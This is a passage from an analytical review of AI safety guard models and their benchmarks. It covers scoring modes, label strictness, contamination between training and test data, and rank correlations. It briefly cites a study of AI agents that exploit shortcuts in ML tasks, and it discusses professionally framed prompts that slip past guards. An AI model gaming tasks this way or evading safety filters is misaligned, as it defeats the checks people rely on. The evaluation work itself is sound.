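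The published figure has some merit, because an operator can choose a mode to suit its own policy, and a guard with two modes is more useful than a guard with one. But the average is based on the better mode for each benchmark, and an operator would have to label some of its own messages to find out which mode was better. The rival guards were also scored without this advantage. Any guard that produces a probability could use a different threshold for each benchmark, and its average would rise too.

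In an ablation, the team trained the 4-billion-parameter version without the controversial label, and the results suggest that the whole improvement comes from the choice of mode. This two-label guard averages 85.8 on the seven prompt benchmarks. The three-label guard averages slightly less in either fixed mode (85.6 in strict and 85.1 in loose), but 89.4 with the better mode for each benchmark. The ablation doesn't test an adjustable threshold on the two-label guard, which might have achieved much the same thing as the third label.

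The choice of mode hardly affects Qwen3Guard's scores on chatbot responses. The 8-billion-parameter version has a published average of 83.9 on seven response benchmarks and would average 83.6 if strict mode were used for all of them. WildGuard-7B, the next-best model on these benchmarks, averages 79.9. Qwen3Guard's lead on responses therefore doesn't depend on the choice of mode, unlike its lead on prompts.

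### Two philosophies of filtering, or two shares of harm

The Qwen Team attributes the pattern on prompts to different approaches to moderation. It suggests that some benchmarks take a "trust-but-verify" approach, labeling a borderline prompt as safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer it safely. Others follow a "prevent-at-source" strategy and label a risky prompt as unsafe even if the answer might have been harmless. This would explain why the modes differ by up to 15 points on prompts but by at most about 6 on responses, where there is no later stage to rely on.

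The share of harmful prompts is a competing explanation, at least for ToxicChat. Strict mode catches more harm but raises more false alarms, which lower its F1 more when most prompts are safe. The Qwen Team generally followed WildGuard's test settings, so they probably used the human-labelled part of ToxicChat, where 12.7% of prompts are harmful, compared with 44% in WildGuardTest. If strict mode had a recall of 90.6% and a false-positive rate of 10.5% on both benchmarks, and loose mode had 75.8% and 1.1%, the resulting scores would match all four published scores to within about 0.1 points. With those rates, loose mode would score higher on ToxicChat and strict mode on WildGuardTest even if the two benchmarks had identical policies.

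Prevalence can't explain the other large gaps. At the 31% prevalence of the OpenAI moderation set, the same rates would give both modes an F1 of about 85, but strict mode scored 68.8. On the Aegis prompts, about 65% of which are harmful, loose mode would score about 86, but it scored 76.0. Strict mode must flag unusually many texts labeled safe in the OpenAI set, and loose mode must miss unusually many prompts labeled harmful in Aegis.

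WildGuard-7B scored 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on the OpenAI set, a pattern similar to Qwen3Guard's in strict mode. ShieldGemma-9B scored 70.3 and 82.1, which resembles Qwen3Guard's pattern in loose mode. ShieldGemma's narrow list of harms explains its low score on WildGuardTest better than strictness does, since Qwen3Guard scored 85.6 on that benchmark even in loose mode.

Even where the labels differ in strictness, the idea that they reflect two philosophies of moderation doesn't fit their history very well. Few passages in the OpenAI set are requests where a safe reply could make up for a risky prompt, and ToxicChat's annotators followed definitions of offensive language. Neither set's labelling procedure addresses whether to filter before or after the chatbot replies.

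A simpler explanation is that prompts leave more room for judgement than responses do. A question about poisons may come from a novelist or from someone planning to poison a person, and the annotator has to guess which. With a response, annotators can check whether it contains dangerous instructions, so those with different attitudes to risk will agree more often.

### Changing only the policy

Changing a guard's instructions can affect its scores as much as changing its mode. In the GuardBench comparison described earlier, replacing Mistral's moderation policy with MD-Judge's raised Mistral's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.415 to 0.671.

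According to Bassani and Sanchez, the two policies overlap a good deal in meaning and differ mainly in wording and structure. The gain may therefore come just from MD-Judge's policy being easier for Mistral to follow, so it is not clear evidence that the policy matches ToxicChat's definition of harm.

The results on other data sets support that reading. With the new policy, Mistral did better on 32 of the 36 English sets. Its recall rose on 17 of the 19 sets with only harmful items, including from 0.300 to 0.875 on a small set of controversial instructions. Its F1 rose on 15 of the 17 sets that include safe items. A guard that simply became stricter would be expected to do worse than this on the sets with safe items, unless it had previously been too lenient on nearly every set.

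Some scores dropped sharply. Recall on questions from the Do-Anything-Now collection fell from 0.810 to 0.574, and F1 on the conversations in HarmfulQA fell from 0.648 to 0.427. A developer who tested the new policy only on ToxicChat would have missed these drops.

The published figures don't show why the ToxicChat score improved. An F1 of 0.415 at 7% prevalence could come from a guard that catches 90% of toxic prompts and wrongly flags 19% of safe ones, or from one that catches only 26% and raises no false alarms. The new wording may have made Mistral less strict in the first case or more strict in the second. Bassani and Sanchez didn't ask any guard to apply a deliberately permissive policy, which would have tested strictness more directly.

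Guards are hard to compare because a score depends on both the guard and its instructions. A 26-point change from rewriting a prompt is larger than most gaps between guards in published rankings.

### How much strictness depends on provenance

In Qwen3Guard's results, loose mode does better on ToxicChat, the only log-based benchmark of the seven, and strict mode does better on the elicited and generated ones. This is weak evidence that real prompts come with lenient labels, because ToxicChat is a single benchmark and its low prevalence could explain its result. Loose mode also does better on the OpenAI set, which contains no chat logs.

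Two of strict mode's five wins are also uninformative, because SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench have no safe prompts on which it could raise false alarms.

Experiments that hold the texts constant give better evidence that labellers' choices matter. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five researchers relabelled 100 texts from each of three toxicity data sets. They gave each text one label under a strict reading and one under a relaxed reading, and the two could differ. Neither set matched the original labels perfectly.

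The two Aegis versions of Llama Guard show how one labeling decision affects a guard's scores. Both learned from the same texts and the same annotators, but the defensive version learned to treat texts labeled "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the permissive version learned to treat them as safe. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, the defensive version scored 0.577 on ToxicChat and 0.658 on the OpenAI set, while the permissive version scored 0.678 and 0.756. The gap of about 10 points on each set therefore came from the treatment of one label.

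The labeling of ambiguous prompts may also explain why strict mode does so well on Aegis. About 65% of the Aegis prompts that guard developers use are labeled harmful, which suggests that whoever prepared them counted the ambiguous ones as harmful. Counting them as safe would have made the benchmark more lenient and might have removed much of strict mode's 15-point lead, even with the same prompts.

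The source of a benchmark affects strictness indirectly, because it limits the choices that labellers have. When a generated prompt takes its label only from the instruction used to generate it, every weak attempt at a harmful request counts as harmful, which favours a strict guard. Chat logs come with no such instruction, so labellers have to decide which borderline cases are harmful. ToxicChat based this decision on offensive language. Applying the Aegis categories to the same prompts would probably have labelled many more of them as harmful, because those categories cover requests for help with a crime, which need not contain offensive language.

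## Overlap between training data and test data

A guard model may score well on a benchmark because its training data included the benchmark's texts or very similar ones. Such a score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on other data. How much the overlap inflates the score depends on how similar the training and test texts are and on whether the training data also included the benchmark's labels.

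### Four degrees of overlap

Overlap is closest when the same items appear in both the training data and the test. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 test items of PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, in the training data of their own guard. They had added the test set as a source of Polish examples. The guard scored an F1 of 0.997 on PL-Guard at telling safe texts from unsafe ones. It also seemed completely robust to disguised versions of the same prompts, but 765 of the 900 disguised versions were in its training data too. On four other Polish benchmarks, from which the team had removed every exact match, its F1 ranged from 0.562 to 0.671. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because those benchmarks define harm differently, but the team was right to exclude PL-Guard from its results.

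If the training data contains a paraphrase or translation of a test item, the guard has learned from the same request in different words. A search of the training data for the item's original text will not find this overlap.

A training set and a benchmark can also overlap because both include prompts from the same older collection. A developer may therefore have trained on a benchmark's prompts, possibly with different labels, without ever opening the benchmark.

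Many benchmarks come with an official training set. Training a guard model on it is legitimate because the test items stay unseen, but it gives the guard an advantage on that benchmark over guards trained on other data. The training set contains the same kinds of prompts as the test set, labelled under the same policy and often by the same annotators.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies contamination by the safeguards it defeats, also describes a looser kind of overlap, in which a test item is new but follows a pattern that appeared many times in the training data. WildGuard may benefit from this on XSTest, because GPT-4 wrote some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts to imitate XSTest's ten types of safe question. Mozilla.ai's documentation lists WildGuard's false-positive rate as 1.2% on XSTest and 79% on OR-Bench, another test of unnecessary refusals. OR-Bench seems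 to be harder, since the NVIDIA guard mentioned earlier also did worse on it, but the gap between the two benchmarks is nearly twice as wide for WildGuard.

### Which guards trained on which data

Most of the guards in the table below trained on a few families of data. One of them is HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small guard for Russian and English. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) checked its training data against its benchmarks in unusual detail.

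| Guard | Safety data named as training sources | Related benchmarks used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts from Anthropic's red-team conversations | Its own test set, from the same conversations |
| WildGuard | WildGuardTrain, including prompts from Anthropic's data and from chat logs | WildGuardTest, Aegis 1.0, ToxicChat |
| NemoGuard-8B | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Aegis 2.0, WildGuard, BeaverTails, its own synthetic data | Aegis 1.0 and 2.0, WildGuardTest, BeaverTails |
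| GSPR | Aegis, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, WildGuard, OR-Bench, GuardSet-X | Aegis, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, WildGuardTest |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | WildGuardMix, Anthropic's red-team data, Do-Not-Answer, Russian data | Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million items from unnamed sources | Unknown |

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote many of the prompts used for this table. The same opening question from an attack could appear in BeaverTails with an answer from Alpaca, in Aegis with an answer from Mistral, and in WildGuardTrain with a label from GPT-4. Rao and colleagues say that the Anthropic prompts they used include the subsets that make up the Aegis 1.0 training split. WildGuard's F1 of 89.4 on the Aegis 1.0 test prompts therefore does not measure its performance on unfamiliar material.

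The test set of such a collection may also closely resemble its training set. A small group wrote most of the attacks in Anthropic's collection, some of them from templates, so a random split can put nearly identical attacks in both sets. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists having samples from the same source in both sets as one way that test information reaches a model.

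Nandwana and colleagues criticise earlier work for taking prompts from HH-RLHF and similar collections, because this limits variety. But they trained on Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails as well as their own synthetic prompts, and those three datasets contain many of the older prompts.

Li and colleagues handle the problem better by reporting results separately for familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks, but even the unfamiliar group may overlap with their guard's training data. It includes Do-Not-Answer, which supplied some of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, and the guard may have been trained on Aegis 2.0.

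Chat logs can also come from the same source. ToxicChat and part of LMSYS-Chat-1M both come from the public Vicuna demo, and WildGuard's training data includes prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. That shared source might help explain why WildGuard did so much worse on ToxicChat when its developers left the chat logs out of its training data. The logs could have included some of the prompts in ToxicChat, or just prompts from the same users in the same months.

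### How large the home advantage is

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* allows a comparison of WildGuard and NemoGuard on each other's home benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | WildGuard-7B | NemoGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.9 | 81.6 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 80.7 | 86.8 |
| Aegis 1.0, prompts | 89.4 | 81.4 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 83.2 | 87.6 |

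NemoGuard and WildGuard each beat the other by 6 or 7 points on prompts from the same source as its own training data. NemoGuard also has the best score of any guard in the report on Aegis 2.0 prompts, and WildGuard ties with Qwen3Guard-8B for the best score on WildGuardTest prompts.

The pattern doesn't hold for responses, where WildGuard scores lower than NemoGuard on WildGuardTest. NemoGuard also scores 8 points lower than WildGuard on Aegis 1.0, even though its training set was developed from that collection. This may be because guard developers seem to count ambiguous prompts in Aegis 1.0 as harmful. If NemoGuard learned a different rule for labelling these prompts, being trained on similar ones would not help it much.

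The guards in these comparisons differ in more than their training data, so the comparisons cannot isolate its effect. In the earlier experiment with Mistral and MD-Judge, only the training differed, and the gains also came mainly on familiar sources. Familiar wording does not fully explain those gains, because the guard also learned how each dataset's annotators separated safe from unsafe content.

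Published tables don't always distinguish exposure to test items from a home advantage, which a guard has when the test data come from the same source as its training data. Mozilla.ai's page for the guard from Rao and colleagues gives WildGuard an F1 of 0.956 on "wildguardmix", with a contamination warning. WildGuardMix contains both the training and test sets, and the page does not specify which part the score covers. If the score includes training items, it measures memory. If it covers only WildGuardTest, the warning refers to the home advantage, and the score is still nearly 7 points above the one WildGuard's developers reported.

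### Searching for matching text

Developers can look for overlap by comparing the training and test texts directly. Górski and colleagues searched for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. This check finds identical texts but misses a copy if even one word has been changed. They note that it cannot show that two data sets are independent. For example, 38% of the data they used to set their guard's thresholds came from PolEval, a Polish corpus that also supplied one of their benchmarks.

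A more flexible method searches for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or word fragments. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small general-purpose language model, describes a check that rejected a training example if it shared a 13-gram with a test item and the two texts also closely matched overall. This removed 23 examples. The report describes the check as an engineering control that does not prove zero contamination.

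Long n-grams are poorly suited to detecting overlap in guard benchmarks because many prompts are too short. BeaverTails prompts average just under 14 words, so a large share contain no 13-word sequence.

Matching on short n-grams can remove too much training data. Oblakov and colleagues first tried runs of four characters, which would have removed 92% to 96% of their candidate training data, so they switched to runs of three words. A stricter rule for near matches then deleted too many of the safe prompts they had paired with harmful ones on the same topic. Guard data is particularly prone to this problem because two prompts can share nearly all their words and need opposite labels.

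After training, the team scanned its whole training set for each benchmark's items. To check that the scan worked, they planted test items in the training data, and it found them all. It also found these overlaps:

| Benchmark | Share of items found in the training data |
|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 21.3% |
| S-Eval, attack prompts | 10.0% |
| ToxicChat, both halves | 3.2% |
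| OpenAI moderation set | 0.42% |
| English prompt injections | 0.07% |

The scan compares texts only within a language, so it can miss translated items. The Russian and English injection sets in the first and last rows are translations of the same 4,417 items, yet the scan found more than a quarter of one set in the training data and only 0.07% of the other. The guard may still have trained on the attacks in the set with the lower figure. The scan can also miss text disguised by swapping or inserting characters.

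The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team tried to remove Aegis 2.0 items before training, but 176 substantive prompts in the training data still matched Aegis 2.0 word for word. Many of these matches probably come from shared source datasets, since HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on Anthropic's red-team data and Do-Not-Answer, and Aegis 2.0 draws on HH-RLHF and Do-Not-Answer.

### Searching for similar meaning

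Embeddings can reveal paraphrases that share few words. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to check for overlap between the training and test data of a guard that judges the actions of AI agents. For each test example, they found the training example with the most similar embedding. When they compared only the user's instructions, the similarity was below 0.90, out of a maximum of 1, for at least 99.7% of the examples in every benchmark. The descriptions of the agents' tools were much more alike.

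A similarity cut-off such as 0.90 is somewhat arbitrary, and a neighbour search can wrongly report an overlap between a safe prompt and a similarly worded harmful one. It can also miss overlap between prompts made from the same template, because they may concern different subjects.

Zheng and colleagues generated StepGuard's training data by sampling tools and risks in the manner of ATBench, one of their five test sets. On ATBench, StepGuard is 5 points more accurate than GPT-5.4, a much larger general-purpose model. On the two other benchmarks that consist of complete agent runs, it is almost 3 points less accurate. ATBench may suit StepGuard for other reasons, but an advantage from similarly generated training data would produce this pattern, and the neighbour search is not designed to detect such an advantage.

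All these methods require access to the training data, so usually only the developer can use them. Górski and colleagues could check their own guard but not Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. Overlap may therefore have inflated the results of those two guards on the same Polish benchmarks, and no one outside their developers can tell.

### Whether overlap raised the scores

Finding overlap between training and test data doesn't show that it raised a guard model's score. Oblakov and colleagues removed the 199 Aegis 2.0 prompts that exactly matched training data, about a tenth of the test set, and their guard's F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Removing every prompt with at least half its text in the training data lowered F1 to 0.809. On most of the other benchmarks, removals changed F1 by no more than 1.7 points.

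Exact matches may have had no effect because the training data took its labels from other sources, so a guard that memorized an Aegis prompt might have learned the wrong answer for this test. In PL-Guard's case, the training data included both the items and their labels.

Oblakov and colleagues also found that the training data for NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 overlapped the test portions of Aegis 2.0. In their tests, this guard scored 0.87 on the prompts, only a point ahead of four other guards, and another guard scored higher on the responses.

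Removing overlapping items from a test set can fail to show whether the overlap raised the score when that score is close to the maximum. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections, so removing items could not change its recall much, and its developers decline to treat the 99.9% recall as an independent estimate. In S-Eval, all the overlap was in one category of jailbreak, whose standard wrappers appear word for word in the training data. The guard caught 99.6% of that category and 78.4% of the rest. Exposure to the wrappers during training may explain part of that difference, but the category could also be easier to detect.

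A stronger test is to remove the overlap from the training data and train again. Zheng and colleagues removed the 186 of their 3,000 initial training examples whose tools closely resembled those in a benchmark. Average F1 over four benchmarks went from 80.9 to 81.1, although individual scores changed by up to 4 points in both directions. They trained once on each version of the data, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

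### Young's 145 new prompts

Someone without access to the training data can instead write new prompts and see whether guards do worse on them than on public ones. In 2025, Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had both the highest accuracy on the public prompts and the widest gap, falling from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. Young considers contamination a possible cause and recommends judging guards by how well they generalise rather than by overall accuracy.

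However, the new prompts are also more often harmful than the public ones. The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than its stated total, but its other counts imply that 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful (62%), compared with 135 of the 145 new ones (93%). Because Young measured accuracy, a guard that never flagged anything would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, a gap of 32 points without any contamination. One of the ten guards, a community version of Llama Guard, rarely flagged anything, catching 4.5% of harmful prompts and passing 99.4% of safe ones.

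Young's published figures are detailed enough to estimate recall for each group. The estimates for seven guards are ranges because the paper does not give each guard's results on the ten safe new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
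| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B has an accuracy gap of 26 points, but its recall is about the same on both groups, so the gap comes almost entirely from the difference in the share of harmful prompts. That difference alone does not explain Qwen3Guard's gap, because its recall fell from about 90% to about a third.

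Granite Guardian 3.2-5B has a small gap but performed poorly, catching only half of the harmful prompts in either group. Young also reports that it let through just 12.5% of harmful prompts, so more than a third presumably got an answer that the scoring software could not read as a verdict. The guard sometimes wrote the harmful content itself instead of classifying the request. It and Llama Guard 3 1B, which has the second-smallest gap, also misclassified about 35% of the safe prompts, but these errors have little effect on the overall score because 93% of the set is harmful.

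The large drop in recall for the better guards may reflect differences in the type of prompt. Most of the public harmful prompts are known jailbreaks or blunt requests. The new ones often present the request as research or company business, and Young wrote them thinking of attacks that seemed likely to succeed. The type of prompt has a large effect even within the public set. Across all ten guards, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's categories of blunt request but 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet.

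Some of the new labels may also be stricter than the guards' policies. One new prompt that Young gives as an example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many annotators would call this prompt safe out of context. Young reports very high agreement between annotators on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89), but annotators can agree with each other and still be stricter than a guard's developers.

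Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination, since it could also reflect a shift in content, a dependence on familiar styles or a real difference in ability. The study is good evidence that high scores on public prompts don't carry over to subtle, professionally framed ones. It doesn't distinguish a guard that memorised JailbreakBench from one that never saw it and recognises only blunt requests.

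### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), which presents the team's own detector, a combination of small neural networks, reports a more extreme drop for a rival detector, protectai-v2. The rival had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the team and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorised public data.

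The two sets test different tasks. The 50 prompts consist of prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless messages. The JailbreakBench set, despite its name, contains plain requests, half of them harmful, with no jailbreak added. Protectai-v2 is a prompt-injection detector, which detects text meant to override a chatbot's instructions. It flagged none of the harmful JailbreakBench requests and about 1% of the harmless ones. A request for help with a crime is harmful but is not an injection, so a detector that doesn't flag it may be working as designed.

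Other injection detectors have similar trouble. Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 guards on a broad set of benchmarks, and three that specialised in injections had extreme error rates. One missed 98.9% of harmful items, and another flagged every safe item.

Protectai-v2's F1 of zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues describe it as the best F1 over all thresholds, but a low enough threshold would flag all 200 prompts and score 0.67. They must have used a fixed threshold for this model or tried too narrow a range. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.60, a little better than guessing.

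They also don't show that protectai-v2 had seen the first set. They say the model that wrote the 50 prompts may have reproduced well-known attacks, but they report no matches with protectai-v2's training data. They treat JailbreakBench as unseen, but it is one of the public collections in Young's study, where familiarity with it is supposed to raise scores. Their result shows that a detector can be excellent at one task and useless at another, but it provides little evidence of contamination.

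### Which benchmarks are most exposed

Elicited benchmarks seem the most likely to contain items that were copied from training data or derived from the same sources. People's attacks on chatbots are expensive to collect, so developers reuse the few public collections for both training and testing. In Oblakov and colleagues' scan of one guard's training data, Aegis 2.0 had a much larger overlap than ToxicChat or the OpenAI moderation set, but the order could differ for a guard trained on other sources.

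Generated benchmarks are more prone to overlap in style and method. Developers can easily avoid exact copies by generating new items, but the training and test items often come from the same generator and the same list of harms, as with WildGuardTest. A search for matching text would reveal little of this overlap, even if the developer's own guard model gained a large advantage from it.

A fresh sample of chat logs is the least likely to overlap with training data, because nobody could have trained on messages that users had not yet written. This advantage ends when the sample is published, particularly if it comes with a training split, as ToxicChat does. Even new logs will include some old attacks, because users copy popular jailbreaks from one another.

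A benchmark can also influence a guard without entering its training data. If developers repeatedly test versions of a guard on the same set and keep the best one, the final score will be somewhat too high. Oblakov and colleagues used three of their own test sets this way and reserved a fourth until the guard was finished. On the first three, the guard wrongly flagged 4% to 19% of safe responses where they measured this in the same run. On the reserved set, it wrongly flagged 56%. Repeated testing is probably not the main cause of this difference, because the reserved set consisted of unusual responses that continued role-play from jailbreak attempts.

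### What a clean test would need

To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would need to draw public and private test items from the same pool. The same writers or generator would produce the pool under one set of instructions, and the same annotators would label it. The researchers would then split the pool at random, publish one half and keep the other private. Apart from chance, any later gap in a guard model's scores between the halves could not come from differences in style, difficulty, labeling strictness or the share of harmful items.

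Guards finished before publication should do equally well on the published and unpublished halves, so they would serve as a check. If guards trained afterwards did better on the published half, the difference would measure how much exposure to the items raised their scores. The halves would have to be fairly large, because with 500 harmful items in each and a recall of about 85%, chance alone could produce a gap of 4 percentage points in either direction. With 2,000 in each, that gap would be about 2 points.

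Using a private half to test for overlap is easiest with generated benchmarks, if the original generator is still available. For logs, the private half would have to come from the same service and the same weeks, because users and their jailbreaks change. Researchers who collect elicited prompts would have to set half aside at the start, since they could not easily bring the same crowdworkers back years later.

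Even this test would not measure a home advantage, because both halves would be equally similar in style to the guard's related training data. To measure that advantage, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the related data, and test both versions on that benchmark and an unrelated one.

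## Whether guard rankings hold across sources

An operator choosing between guards needs to know how they rank, and a new benchmark that lowered every guard's score by ten points would leave the ranking unchanged. ShieldGemma and WildGuard rank in opposite orders on the OpenAI moderation set and WildGuardTest, but one pair could be an exception. Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank a whole group of guards.

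### Spearman's rank correlation

To calculate Spearman's rank correlation, rank the guards on each benchmark, with 1 for the highest score. For each guard, take the difference *d* between its two ranks. With *n* guards and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the guards rank in the same order on both benchmarks, −1 means exactly the reverse order, and 0 means no overall relation. Guards with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Because ρ uses only the order, it doesn't matter if one benchmark is harder than the other, but a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20.

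### Seven guards on seven sets of prompts

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on English prompts for seven guards from other developers. The table leaves out Qwen3Guard because its rank depends on whether it runs in strict or loose mode.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 12B | WildGuard-7B | ShieldGemma-9B | ShieldGemma-27B | NemoGuard-8B | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
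| ToxicChat | 53.8 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 72.9 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI set | 79.5 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 71.5 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 80.7 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 99.0 | 97.2 | 98.9 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 75.2 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 76.4 | 73.0 | 88.9 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 81.6 | 88.1 |

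The Qwen Team reports no rank correlations, so the ones below are calculated here from its scores. The full working for ToxicChat and HarmBench follows.

| Guard | Rank on ToxicChat | Rank on HarmBench | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
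| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | | 80 |

With seven guards, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 7 × 48 = 336, so ρ = 1 − 480 ÷ 336 = −0.43. Guards that do well on ToxicChat tend to do somewhat worse on HarmBench. The same calculation for every pair of benchmarks gives this:

| | OpenAI set | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
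| ToxicChat | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.07 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI set | | −0.21 | 0.07 | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Aegis | | | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Aegis 2.0 | | | | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | | | | | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| HarmBench | | | | | | 0.68 |

Guard rankings on the last five benchmarks all agree to some degree, with an average correlation of 0.70. Four of these benchmarks are elicited and WildGuardTest is generated, so whether people or a model wrote the harmful requests makes little difference to the rankings in this table. Rankings on the other two benchmarks differ from these. ToxicChat's average correlation with the five is 0.19, and the OpenAI set's is −0.40.

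WildGuard ranks first on WildGuardTest but last on the OpenAI set, and ShieldGemma-9B does the reverse. NemoGuard and PolyGuard are safer choices for a developer because neither ranks below fifth on any of the seven benchmarks.

### How much seven guards can show

With only seven guards, strong correlations can arise by chance. If two benchmarks ranked the guards at random, ρ would be at least 0.79 in absolute value about one time in 20, and at least 0.64 about one time in seven. Only five of the 21 correlations reach 0.79 in absolute value, and all five are positive. The evidence that the elicited and generated sets agree with each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that the OpenAI set reverses their order.

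The seven guards also come from only five families, and guards from the same family tend to rank close together. Keeping only one Llama Guard and one ShieldGemma tests how much this matters. The ρ between ToxicChat and WildGuardTest is 0.5 with the smaller version of each guard and −0.2 with the larger versions, so the 0.25 in the table is close to uninformative. The other correlations are steadier. Aegis and WildGuardTest stay at 0.8 or above, and the OpenAI set and WildGuardTest stay negative, at −0.9 and −0.5.

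Both ShieldGemma models contribute heavily to the negative correlations. Without them, the correlation between the OpenAI set and WildGuardTest weakens from −0.64 to −0.3. Their narrow policy fits the OpenAI set's categories much better than WildGuardTest's, so part of the apparent reversal in rankings comes from the content these two related guards were designed to detect.

The correlation between the HarmBench and ToxicChat rankings also depends on small differences near the top of HarmBench. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and PolyGuard score within 0.3 points of each other on HarmBench, a difference of about two requests in 300. Reversing their order would change the correlation from −0.43 to −0.21.

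Including Qwen3Guard-8B would lower the correlation between ToxicChat and WildGuardTest to 0.07 in strict mode or raise it to 0.33 in loose mode, so doing this wouldn't settle whether guard rankings hold across sources.

The table also does not separate the effect of a benchmark's source from the effect of its prevalence of harmful items. The two sets that stand apart, ToxicChat and the OpenAI set, also have the lowest shares of harmful items, at about 13% (for the version of ToxicChat probably used) and 31%. The rest range from 44% to 100%. A change in prevalence can reverse the order of two guards even if the texts stay the same. Strictness of labelling and home advantage can also affect the order.

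### The same benchmark with a different task

Three of these benchmarks also test guards on chatbot responses, so each one's prompt and response rankings can be compared. If rankings mostly reflected how well each guard judges prompts or responses, the rankings from two prompt benchmarks should agree more closely than the prompt and response rankings from a single benchmark.

In the Qwen Team's scores, the rankings of seven guards agree more between prompts and responses on the same benchmark than between benchmarks on the same task. The correlation between the prompt and response rankings is 0.89 on WildGuardTest and 0.82 on both HarmBench and Aegis 2.0. Between different benchmarks among these three, the correlations average 0.57 for prompts and 0.36 for responses.

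At least for these guards, the choice of benchmark affects the ranking more than whether the guard reads prompts or responses. Besides the text's author, prompts and responses from one benchmark share a list of harms and often the same annotators. A guard trained on related data may also have an advantage on both.

XSTest is the exception among the response benchmarks. It correlates negatively with four of the other six, partly because PolyGuard ranks last on XSTest and first on WildGuardTest's responses.

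### Rankings on live traffic

None of the seven prompt sets except ToxicChat contains messages from a running service. Ming and colleagues' results, described earlier, include four test sets from customers' live traffic and six guards, among them two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard. Ranking those guards by F1 gives the following correlations with the public Aegis set:

| Live test set | Rank correlation with Aegis |
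|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 0.43 |
| Help with gambling | 0.49 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | −0.60 |
| Territorial misinformation | 0.77 |

Aegis is thus a poor guide to which guard will do best on a particular kind of live threat, but the live sets agree with each other no better than they agree with Aegis. The guards rank almost identically on role-play jailbreaks and gambling (0.94), while their rankings on the two kinds of misinformation have a correlation of −0.49. All four sets come from the same company's traffic, so the kind of harm can change the ranking even when the source stays the same. These figures are even rougher than the Qwen Team's, because they cover six guards from four families and several F1 scores for territorial misinformation are close to zero.

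### A test of 14 guards

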